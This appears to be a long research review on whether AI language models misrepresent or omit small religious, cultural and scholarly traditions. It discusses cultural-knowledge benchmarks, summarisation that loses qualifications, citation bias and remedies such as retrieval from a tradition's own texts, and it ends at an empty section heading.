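Both AllFaith and the conversion study assume that people will ask chatbots for moral guidance and that the answers should treat religion better. *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, from the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, questions whether AI should be a source of ethical guidance at all, pointing out that it has no lived experience, no moral accountability and no part in the communities that shape people's judgement. It also notes that the AllFaith study didn't examine whether models represent Pagan, Indigenous or polytheist traditions accurately, or at all.

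The objection is strongest for traditions that people learn by taking part. A grieving follower of Sarna needs someone who knows the rites, and no list of religious perspectives can replace that person. On this view, a model behaves well when it refers people to somebody else, even if it never mentions God. But it still has to suggest somebody. Wingate complains that models send people to friends, teachers and therapists but not to clergy. Adding "a pastor, a rabbi or an imam" to the list would satisfy him and raise the AllFaith score, but a Pagan's priestess would still be missing from it.

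## Does the gap close as models improve? Tests of low-resource cultural knowledge

If models misdescribe small traditions mainly because they have learned too little about them, the problem should shrink as models improve, even if no one works on it directly. Few researchers have tested several generations of models on a religious tradition, but researchers have run similar tests on everyday culture, asking models what people in different places eat at festivals, how they bury their dead and what their proverbs mean. Many of these cultures are low-resource, meaning that models have little digitised text about them to learn from.

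### How the tests are built

In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked the same 500 questions about 16 countries and regions. Native speakers proposed questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as which street food people like. The researchers dropped questions that applied to only one country, put each country's name into the rest and had native speakers translate them. Five people from each place answered, and a model's short answer counted as correct if any of them had given it.

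BLEnD uses the same questions for every region, which makes the scores comparable but produces some odd questions. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) point to one about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. The initial filter is a bigger problem for small traditions. It removed questions that apply to only one region, so BLEnD covers only the parts of a culture that have a counterpart elsewhere. A question about Sarna's spring festival, for example, would have been dropped.

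Other researchers write separate questions for each culture, often about its history, geography and literature. Branco and colleagues object that this hides the gap, because every model can learn such facts from the web. In one test of Chinese and Spanish culture, most models scored between 70% and 90% when the test came out. Branco and colleagues also object to naming the country in the question, since someone in China wouldn't write "in China". A test that names the culture measures what a model can produce when prompted, which may be very different from its default answer.

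The answer format can matter even more. In BLEnD's multiple-choice version, the three wrong options are other countries' answers, so a model can find the right one by recognising where the others come from. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in both formats. On short-answer questions in English, it got 72% right for Australia and 43% for Morocco. On multiple choice, it got 90% right for Australia and 85% for Morocco. The gap shrank from 29 points to five, although the model knew no more about Morocco. It shrank partly because the multiple-choice version keeps only questions with a clear local answer.

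Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-answer form. The Igbo are a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria. The researchers wrote 296 questions from community sources on subjects such as festivals, religion, burial and proverbs, and native speakers checked them. A native-speaking linguist then graded eight models' free answers to 59 of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97% of the time, but only 26% of its free answers were fully correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87% and 2%.

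A model could reject some of the wrong options without knowing anything about the culture. For example, one Igbo proverb means that people share resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family. One of the wrong options was that people must divide everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism".

The free-form answers may also have been better than their grades, because one person graded all of them and almost never gave half marks. Gemini's average of 0.531 out of 2 implies only about two half-right answers among 177, which seems low for questions about what a proverb means.

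Grading by software can distort the results in either direction. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept a short answer only if its words match a respondent's, after some allowance for grammar and accents. Word matching makes the gap look wider for languages with many word forms. When one team had people regrade its Persian answers, measured accuracy rose by 18 points. Grading by a model can instead hide the gap. Gemini gave the other models' answers about Igbo culture higher marks than the linguist did, and the two agreed little better than chance on whether the content was right.

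### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best-known figures come from the first BLEnD paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites them as showing that models correctly answered 79% of questions about US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. These are averages over 16 models from 2024 or earlier. The Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, so the 12% reflects poor Amharic as well as poor knowledge of Ethiopia. Ousidhoum and colleagues have since tested newer models on the original questions.

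| Models | US (English) | Ethiopia (Amharic) | Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | US minus Ethiopia | US minus Northern Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models, 2024 | 79 | 12 | 21 | 67 | 58 |
| Qwen3 | 78 | 25 | 10 | 54 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 35 | 32 | 45 | 48 |

The absolute gap has narrowed somewhat for the best models. GPT-4, the strongest model in 2024, scored 57 points higher on its best place than on its worst. GPT-4.1's scores for the US and Northern Nigeria are 48 points apart, so its largest gap is at most ten points smaller than GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because the 2024 scores average two versions of each prompt. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did no better on Hausa than the average model had in 2024.

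The relative gap has probably narrowed more. If GPT-4 also scored about 80% on its best place, it scored about 23% on its worst, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. GPT-4.1's ratio between the US and Northern Nigeria is 2.5 to 1. But GPT-4.1 still gets two thirds of the Hausa questions wrong, and the gap narrowed partly because the top scores didn't improve. The average model already scored 79% on the US in 2024. Scores for well-documented cultures may have little room to rise, because five respondents can't list every acceptable answer.

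Language explains only a small part of the remaining gap. GPT-4.1 scored 42% when the Ethiopian questions were in English, which reduces the gap with the US from 45 points to 38. Some of the rest may have little to do with culture, since *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) notes that overall accuracy reflects both culture-specific difficulty and errors in general knowledge.

One newer system appears to have closed the gap completely, but exposure to the test answers may have inflated its scores. It combines GPT-5.2 with retrieval from a collection of cultural documents, and it scored 98% on Ethiopia and 94% on Northern Nigeria in the local languages. BLEnD's answers have been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-5 and Gemini were trained on them, and the system's document collection could also have included them. On the places the organisers added for 2026,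 the system averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without retrieval.

| Place | Language | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | English | 85.2 | 82.2 |
| Ireland | English | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| Sri Lanka | English | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Morocco | English | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2 | 32.0 |

In English, the gap between Singapore's and Morocco's scores narrowed from 42 points to 34, partly because Singapore's score dropped. Morocco's score in Arabic barely moved, and Sri Lanka's in Tamil fell. These results suggest slow and uneven progress, though GPT-5.2 is about a year old and newer models may do better. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested 12 models on a version of the questions with pictures and found that they still did worse on less represented regions, and that larger models didn't reliably do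 better.

### Whose answers the models gave instead

Accuracy scores don't show whether wrong answers came from a dominant culture, and the tests of Islamic law have the same limitation. Myung and colleagues had people classify a sample of GPT-4's mistakes. For North Korea, it tended to answer from South Korea's point of view, and 18% of its answers used words that only South Koreans use. For Azerbaijan, it often described other countries in the Caucasus and sometimes replied in Turkish. These errors lean towards a better-documented neighbour, not towards the United States. AI summaries may likewise distort a small religious tradition more towards its closest large relative than towards the world's largest religion.

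Other mistakes fit the sceptics' account better, because none of them substituted another culture's answer. The graders called 48% of the Ethiopian answers they examined stereotypical. When asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 kept naming *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the occasion. It also invented an Azerbaijani basketball star.

The Igbo results also fit it better. When the questions were in English, the linguist's first label for 93% of the answers was "hallucination", meaning the model had made something up. Some answers fell back on Western norms or generalisations about Africa as a whole, but this was much less often the main fault. The label doesn't show what the model made up, though, and an invented account of an Igbo rite could still borrow from the rites of a better-known people. The eight models were also fairly old when the study appeared in October 2026.

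A model can improve its BLEnD score by ignoring minorities. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer that most local respondents gave. Pinetree, one of the highest-ranked teams, told its models to favour nationally prominent norms where regions differ, and contemporary everyday behaviour over historical or ceremonial customs. These instructions suit the test but would be a poor guide to describing a minority's rites.

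The respondents are also too few to represent a country's minorities. If a tenth of the population belongs to a minority religion and researchers choose five people at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to it. A member who is chosen is likely to be outvoted. A rising score for Ethiopia would therefore show mainly that models know more about what most Ethiopians do.

### When the local language helps

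Asking in the local language could give a model access to knowledge it learned only in that language. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on France in French and 67% in English, but on Morocco it scored lower in Arabic (31%) than in English (43%). Exact matching may account for some of the lower Arabic score, because Moroccan Arabic has no settled spelling.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) tries to explain such reversals by separating a model's skill in a language from its access to cultural knowledge. The knowledge component favoured the local language in 98% of the comparisons, but models handle low-resource languages so badly that the advantage often disappears. Across 13 languages, models answered local questions better in the highest-resource languages than in English, and slightly worse in the lowest-resource ones. The size of the knowledge advantage didn't depend on how much text a language has. It was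 larger for models built in the region, such as Chinese models answering in Chinese.

If this is right, some of the gap should close as models get better at small languages, even if they learn nothing new about the cultures. Gemini's Igbo results are encouraging. Its average mark for cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo. No other model improved, and most gave about equally poor answers in both languages, so they seem not to have learned the material in either.

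### Counting what models say

All of these tests require models to give particular facts. Wright and colleagues instead measured which facts models include in response to open requests, such as for an essay. Their 155 topics include about 30 general ones, such as marriage and human rights, and roughly ten for each of 12 countries: Argentina, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, France, Germany, India, Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. Few of the country topics concern customs or rites, though China's include the Qingming Festival, when families tend their ancestors' graves. They tested 27 versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT released between late 2022 and 2025.

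To count the claims in the responses, the researchers had a Llama model split each response into single claims, three sentences at a time. A second program then grouped two claims only if each implied the other. In one example, a statement about the mathematician Claude Shannon scores 0.94 for similarity with its own denial, but neither implies the other, so they count as two claims. About 14% of the ungrouped claims the researchers checked should have been grouped.

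The researchers measured diversity with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i. D is 100 if a model makes 100 different claims equally often, and lower if it makes a few of them most of the time. For three rulings with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, D is 2.2. If preference tuning squares those shares, as in the earlier example, D falls to 1.4, although all three rulings still appear.

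A model that makes many rare claims needs a larger sample to capture them all, so samples of equal size would understate its diversity. Wright and colleagues estimated what share of each model's possible claims its sample covered, then cut the samples down until those shares were equal.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's was more than five times that of GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier. So far, this goes against the narrowing that Peterson's model predicts. But most of the improvement disappeared when Wright and colleagues scored the same responses by average similarity, the method used in *Artificial Hivemind*.

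However, every model was still less diverse than an ordinary web search. The first 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity of about 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, and the true figure for search is probably higher. Larger models were also less diverse than smaller ones from the same period, perhaps because they memorise more of the common account, so size alone can't explain the rise in diversity over time.

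The benefit of retrieval depends on which sources the software searches. Wright and colleagues' searches from the United States favoured topics about that country. A team in the BLEnD competition that built its own collection of cultural information found nearly the opposite, with retrieval improving answers about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes worsening those about the United States and Britain. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text fills the sources that models search.

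### Why more variety need not mean more local knowledge

Diversity can rise while models' accounts of a country still come mainly from English sources. For example, an older model might make 20 claims about an uprising that appear only in English sources and five that appear only in local ones, all equally often. If a newer model makes 80 English claims and ten local ones, also equally often, diversity rises from 25 to 90 and the number of local claims doubles, but the local share falls from 20% to 11%. In answers of five claims each, the older model would average one local claim per answer, and the newer model about one in every two answers.

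This is consistent with the finding that the models match English Wikipedia more closely than they match many local editions. Wright and colleagues combined all the models for that comparison, so it doesn't show whether the imbalance is shrinking. Asking about the same uprising in Hindi instead of English might also produce a different selection.

The measure also doesn't check whether claims are true. Without retrieval, models made more varied claims about Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil than about most of the other countries. They probably don't know Ethiopia better than France, but a model that is guessing could make a different claim each time, and each one would add to its measured diversity. Wright and colleagues accept that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy, but their data can't separate the two.

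A rise in diversity also matters less to a single reader than to all readers together. The researchers collected 200 responses per topic from each model, but hardly any reader asks about a topic in 200 ways. A minority account that appears in three of those responses adds to the measured diversity, but most people who ask will never see it.

### Languages with many speakers and little text

Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little digital text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a lot of it for its size. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* looks for this mismatch in all 7,613 languages on a standard list. It scores each language on vitality, based on its number of speakers and whether children still learn it, and on its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, datasets and archives. It then splits each score at the median to sort the languages into four groups.

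| | More digital text | Less digital text |
|---|---|---|
| Higher vitality | 33% ("Strongholds") | 27% ("Invisible Giants") |
| Lower vitality | 6% ("Digital Echoes") | 36% ("Fading Voices") |

The published shares add up to 102%. The paper describes the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, but that can't be true of each one, because only about 400 languages have even one million. A language qualifies if it is livelier than the median, and the median language has fewer than 10,000 speakers. The underlying point still holds, since Javanese isn't the only example. Ho and Mundari, which many followers of Sarna speak, each have more than a million speakers and far less text online than Icelandic.

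Many languages in the small Digital Echoes group survive in text because of their past prestige or their use in worship. A tradition with a written liturgy can therefore remain well documented after almost everyone has stopped speaking its language. When a thriving tradition uses a language that people seldom write down, the model's training data may include only outsiders' descriptions of the tradition.

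### What a written test leaves out

Better coverage of small languages would help models only with the parts of an oral tradition that people have written down. One Igbo test question asks for the life lesson in a proverb about a child who hangs his bag as high as his hand can reach. An elder might use the proverb to warn a young man against living beyond his means, or to defend someone who has given only a little. The meaning depends partly on who is speaking and to whom, but the answer key allows only one lesson.

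Uzor and colleagues also changed or removed any question on which their native speakers could not agree, as most careful test writers would. But an oral tradition often has no authoritative text to settle disputes, and two villages may perform the same rite differently without either being wrong. The procedure removes such differences from the test. The researchers also tell models to answer as people from two different Igbo states, but the correct option is the same for both, so the test can't show whether a model knows how their customs differ.

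Much of what a priest or singer passes on is hard to turn into a test question. A transcript of a chant doesn't record its pace, when the drumming stops or how the singer shortens it if rain is coming. An apprentice learns these things by being corrected over many years. Some traditions also reserve certain songs and rites for initiates. A researcher who wrote those down to fill a gap in a benchmark would break the tradition's rules.

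## Does summarising itself narrow a scholarly tradition?

Scholars, unlike village priests and singers, publish most of what they want to pass on, and a user can paste it into a chatbot. The model then doesn't need to know the tradition beforehand. If a point appears in the pasted text but not in the summary, the model dropped it. When the user supplies no text, a missing point is harder to explain, because the model may never have learned it, may have failed to recall it, or may have left it out to save space.

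Tests that give the model the text to summarise therefore show what summarising itself removes. The largest of these tests cover medicine and general science, so they are only indirect evidence of how summarising affects schools of thought.

### Lost qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked each text's conclusions as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. Changing "the drug lowered blood sugar in most of the patients" to "the drug lowers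 blood sugar" would turn a restricted conclusion into a generalised one.

Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts and how many of the models' summaries had a generalised conclusion. The last column is for a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
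|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 (older) | 19 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (older) | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 (older) | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalise more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might encourage it, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Newer models generalised more on the whole, though ChatGPT-4.5 generalised less than GPT-4 Turbo. The errors overwhelmingly made claims broader. When simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened claims in 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed them in three.

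For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts'. If the experts had generalised in 40 articles out of 100, for example, the models would have done so in about 76, or nearly twice as often. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

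The results also depend on the conventions of medical writing. Only 20 of the medical abstracts had generalised conclusions, but 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals did, so few of those were left for the models to broaden. The figure was 91 for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 83 for Llama 2's. Nearly all of the older models' net overgeneralising therefore came from medicine. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense, and changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counted as overgeneralising. The coders didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim.

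The nearest thing to a replication on 2026 models uses a different measure. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then asked GPT-5.4 mini which version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did. When rewriting findings as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 50% of the sentences and lowered that of 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 32% and lowered 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised 15% and lowered 31%. When paraphrasing radiology reports, all three raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The tendency therefore persists in newer models but is not universal.

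Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of generalising by 76%, whereas Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest word distorted certainty more. Instructions worked better in the newer study, where telling models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction to preserve certainty removed most of the imbalance between raising and lowering it. A general request for accuracy may fail because it doesn't specify that a change of scope counts as inaccurate.

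Some qualifications are lost before a model starts summarising. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A research tool blocked by a paywall can read only the abstract. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use.

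### Broader claims and dominant schools

Losing a qualification is an error with a direction, because it makes a claim broader or firmer. But the broader claim need not belong to a dominant school. A summary that turns "some Maliki jurists hold" into "Malikis hold" overgeneralises without giving the Hanafi ruling. It may still hide a minority among the Malikis, as an invented example shows. Suppose a commentary on a household rule reads:

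> The rule reads: "Let the lamp burn until the guest departs." Taren holds that it binds every household, because the text lists no exceptions. Osil replies that it binds only those who can afford the oil, because no rule should ruin the people who keep it. The town schools follow Taren, and the hill villages follow Osil.

A 20-word summary could turn this into a single doctrine:

> The tradition teaches that every household must keep a lamp burning until a guest leaves, as a sign of hospitality.

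Another 20 words could keep the dispute:

> A lamp must burn until a guest leaves. Taren binds every household; Osil exempts those who cannot afford the oil.

The first summary removes "Taren holds" just as a medical summary might remove "among patients in the trial". It attributes one commentator's view to everybody and adds a reason that the commentary doesn't give. The second summary also loses a lot, including both arguments and the fact that the towns and the hills disagree. But its reader knows that a dispute exists and has two names to look up. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that what matters most about an omission is whether the reader can tell that something is missing and find it. They want AI literature tools to report how much a summary removed and how easily a reader could recover it.

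The first summary kept Taren's view only because the example was written that way. A summary that kept Osil's view instead would have misrepresented the towns. To show that compression favours dominant schools, researchers have to find out whose views summaries usually keep.

Models tend to remove disputes when summarising. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) reports that ordinary summaries of conflicting Wikipedia histories presented a consensus that did not exist, and that prompts to preserve the conflict produced better summaries. If one source counts 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a summary that averages them gives 8,250, which neither source supports.

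There is also some evidence about whose views survive summarising. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that many summarising systems select what appears most often, which favours the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured the effect in 18 models. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised the opinions, and a scoring program rated how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

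On tariffs, opinions from people who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On AI, the gap was about 0.02. In a related test, groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gaps are small, and the program's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). A summary that gave each opinion space in proportion to its popularity would also capture rare opinions less well. The study shows that the summaries captured common views better, but not that models favour those views more than a careful human summariser would.

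### Which works models cite

Summarising a field also means choosing which works to mention. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology. Six models then wrote replacements that cited the same number of works, using the sentences on either side of each gap, the paper's title and the section heading.

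The works the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors cited in the same kind of sentence. The difference was much smaller in sentences that criticised earlier work, where two models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did. In those sentences, the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors', a wider age gap than in other kinds of sentence.

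The models also wrote critical sentences less often than people did, 11% to 17% of the time compared with 19%. They replaced critical sentences with ones that supported the cited work in 13% to 31% of cases, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones in only 4% to 8%.

This could matter a great deal to a small school, which often explains its position by saying what it rejects. Post-Keynesian economists dispute much of mainstream theory, and one of their papers would mean something quite different if "unlike the standard model" became "building on the standard model". But an AI model given only the neighbouring sentences often lacks the context to identify what the author objects to. Some of the criticism is therefore missing because the model lacked that context, not because it dropped the criticism. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search made almost no difference.

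Other studies differ on which works models favour. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models favoured famous works but also more recent ones. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models favoured highly cited papers over obscure ones, yet the papers they recommended had fewer citations than the actual key literature. The study found no significant preference based on authors' gender, race or type of country.

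In all these tests the models had to supply the references themselves, so a model might omit a paper because it had never learned about it. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* by giving the models the papers to choose from. They showed 11 models a random 30 at a time from a set of 120 papers on one machine-learning technique, and asked for a short piece citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts.

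When models could cite at most ten papers, the most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the models' citations, compared with about 16% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers, and even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess over random choice. In trial runs without the limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. The shared preference appeared only when the models had to leave out most of the papers, as any summariser must.

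Eight experts who did 53 of the same tasks showed no comparable preference, though one person did 41 of them. The models' preference doesn't show that they favoured a mainstream school. Every paper in the test had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded the classics and the obscure work. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models had learned other people's citation habits or just applied similar criteria for what makes an abstract citable.

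### Other languages and neglected fields

The most striking figures on scholarship in other languages come from an old and very small test. *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert* (2023) asked chatbots about a subject whose scholarship is mostly in Balkan languages. Of the references they gave, 92% were in English, 8% were in German, and none were in a Balkan language. The German share was three works, so the whole sample was only about 38 references. Asking one question in Slovenian produced two English references and a Slovenian one that didn't exist.

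Chatbots now search the web far more, but they don't necessarily find local sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that nine of the ten websites chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although most of the regions in the test were not English-speaking. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* supplied 5.4% of the citations, and the most-cited Russian outlet supplied 2.2%. The study covers news, but similar searches could easily miss a historian's article in Serbian.

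Specialist research tools may have a related problem. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) tested Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, with ten queries about science studies. Asta's reports relied excessively on large multidisciplinary journals and the preprint site arXiv. Such reports would presumably rarely cite a small school of thought that publishes mainly in its own journal, although ten queries in one field can't establish that.

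For disability scholarship, the claim rests on argument from existing literature about AI, education and disability, not on new measurements. In *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, Tali Otmani (2026) says that research on disabled people's experiences often appears in poorly indexed specialist journals, in less widely used languages, or as case studies and participatory projects that rarely enter training data. She argues that models then write about disability in stereotypes or not at all, and that their text becomes training data for later models.

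Each step is plausible, but the article doesn't show how much of the disability literature a model leaves out, or whether the model would still leave it out if someone supplied it. Researchers could test both by removing citations from review articles in disability studies, as Liu and colleagues did for language technology, then repeating the test with the relevant papers supplied.

Tali Otmani's reasoning extends naturally to heterodox economics, meaning schools outside the mainstream such as the post-Keynesians, and to Navya-Nyaya, since few of its texts exist in English. This is an inference from how models treat other fields, not a finding about these schools. Mollema tested ChatGPT on non-Western philosophy by asking it four questions about Akan concepts, but without supplying a text, so the answers can't show what it would drop when summarising an Akan philosopher's essay.

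### Experts leave things out too

Defenders of the models can reply that every summary omits most of its source, and that experts' summaries also favour the mainstream, as encyclopaedias long have. Human scholars are biased too. In Liu and colleagues' test, people cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models did so in less than 2%. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) found bias about the choice of language in 14.79% of peer reviews of papers on a single non-English language, compared with 0.37% for papers on English. Some of that gap is almost inevitable because reviewers seldom ask why a paper studies English, but that habit is itself a bias towards the mainstream.

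Models can also summarise very well. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) reports that experts preferred reviews by OpenScholar, a model built for the purpose, to those by PhD students and postdocs. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* found that when models answered structured questions about cancer research papers, most of their omissions were differences of emphasis rather than misunderstandings.

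These results weaken the claim that models are bad summarisers, but they don't settle whether models narrow a tradition. Readers may like a summary without noticing that it omits a small school. Comparisons with human summaries also have technical problems. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that people often add useful context from outside the source, which scorers can mistake for invention.

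A fairer comparison would give models and experts the same passages and the same word limit. Each passage would describe a dispute between a larger and a smaller school, with equal space for both, and half the passages would present the smaller school first. The tester would count how many disputes each summariser reduced to a single doctrine, and which school's doctrine it was. Suppose the models reduce 40 disputes out of 100 to a single doctrine and keep the larger school's view in 32. If the experts also reduce 40 and keep the larger school's view in 31, the defenders are right. If the experts reduce only ten, or keep each school's view equally often, the models are narrowing the tradition more than people would.

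The experts should come from both schools, because scholars of the larger one might overlook the same things as the models. The tester could also swap the schools' names in half of the passages. If the summaries usually keep whichever view has the larger school's name on it, the model is favouring the more familiar name.

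## What corrects the distortion, and who decides what a faithful account is

### Naming the tradition in the question

The easiest remedy is for users to say which tradition they mean. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps with moral advice. They gave five models 555 dilemmas covering seven religious traditions and a secular one, and posed each in three ways. One version didn't mention the user's faith. Another added a line saying the user was, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by that faith. The third supplied a one-page guide to how a wise companion in the tradition gives advice. After the model's first answer, the user pushed back. Two separate AI model runs then scored the conversation from −1 (advice against the tradition) to +1 (advice that a wise companion would endorse).

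| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated | Guide supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

The single line also made the models treat the traditions more equally. The gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions fell from 0.55 to 0.31 with the line and to 0.23 with the guide. But about one in six of the good first answers got worse when the user pushed back, even though the model knew the user's faith. In one conversation, a Catholic asked whether to approve an assisted death for a dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained why the Church rejects it, but when the user asked it to set the faith aside, it gave a secular answer and its score fell from +1 to −1. A user who asks for this may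 well mean it, so some of these reversals are models doing what people ask.

The scores probably overstate the guide's benefit, because the judges read the same guide. A model could gain marks by agreeing with the guide, even if the guide describes the user's tradition poorly. This happened in an earlier version of the test, which used one guide for six families of Protestants. Lutheran scenarios averaged +0.79 and Methodist ones +0.32, and Kadous and colleagues concluded that the scores were measuring which denomination the guide resembled.

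A guide in the prompt also loses some of its effect as more text comes between it and the question. A companion project instead trained an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on answers written with the guides. On the AllFaith questions, the share of its answers that represented religion meaningfully rose from 1% to 30%. Such training helps people who don't think to name their faith, but it could also push religion on people who don't want it. Axios reports that the AllFaith researchers would prefer models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants to hear about it.

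None of the seven religions is small, so the results may not apply to a school such as the Ibadi. Naming a tradition can't give a model knowledge it lacks, and telling a model whose views to represent can produce a caricature.

### Searching the tradition's own texts

Retrieval can supply what a model hasn't learned. Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, has built a chatbot on Anthropic's Claude that searches the library and links its answers to the sources. According to Sefaria's *Learn about the technology and guardrails of our library chatbot*, the answers should reflect the diversity of Jewish texts instead of giving simple summaries. Sefaria's *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot* describes how the developers checked that answers were accurate, rested on texts in the library and respected Jewish ways of studying. They started with sensitivity and safety, for which they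 built a dataset. Sefaria also bars its AI tools from giving rulings on Jewish law, and uses symbols to show whether a person has reviewed AI-generated text.

If a chatbot links to its sources, a reader can check its answer, but only against books in the library it searches. Karaite Jews, for example, reject the authority of the Talmud. A chatbot that searched mostly rabbinic books would describe them largely in their opponents' words.

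The branch of a tradition that publishes the most can also dominate search results, even if it is small. *Study Finds Chabad Most Cited Jewish Source in AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, tested with 30 questions about Jewish life, cited Chabad in 22 of its answers. Chabad is a Hasidic movement to which only a small share of Jews belong. This is weak evidence, since a family foundation ran the test, a Chabad community site reported it, and some questions concerned the *Tanya*, Chabad's founding text. Still, a movement with a large website could plausibly become AI's default source on a religion in which it is a minority.

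A Sikh project avoids paraphrase. In gurdwaras, Sikh houses of worship, a screen shows the line of scripture that the musicians are singing. *Live Gurbani Tracking* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically by matching the singing to the canonical text. Its developers had seen automatic captions misspell scripture in online videos, so their benchmark gives credit only for an exact canonical line or, where appropriate, a blank screen. The method works because Sikhs agree on the text. It wouldn't help a chatbot explain what a hymn means, since an explanation has no canonical wording to match.

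### Models and collections that communities build

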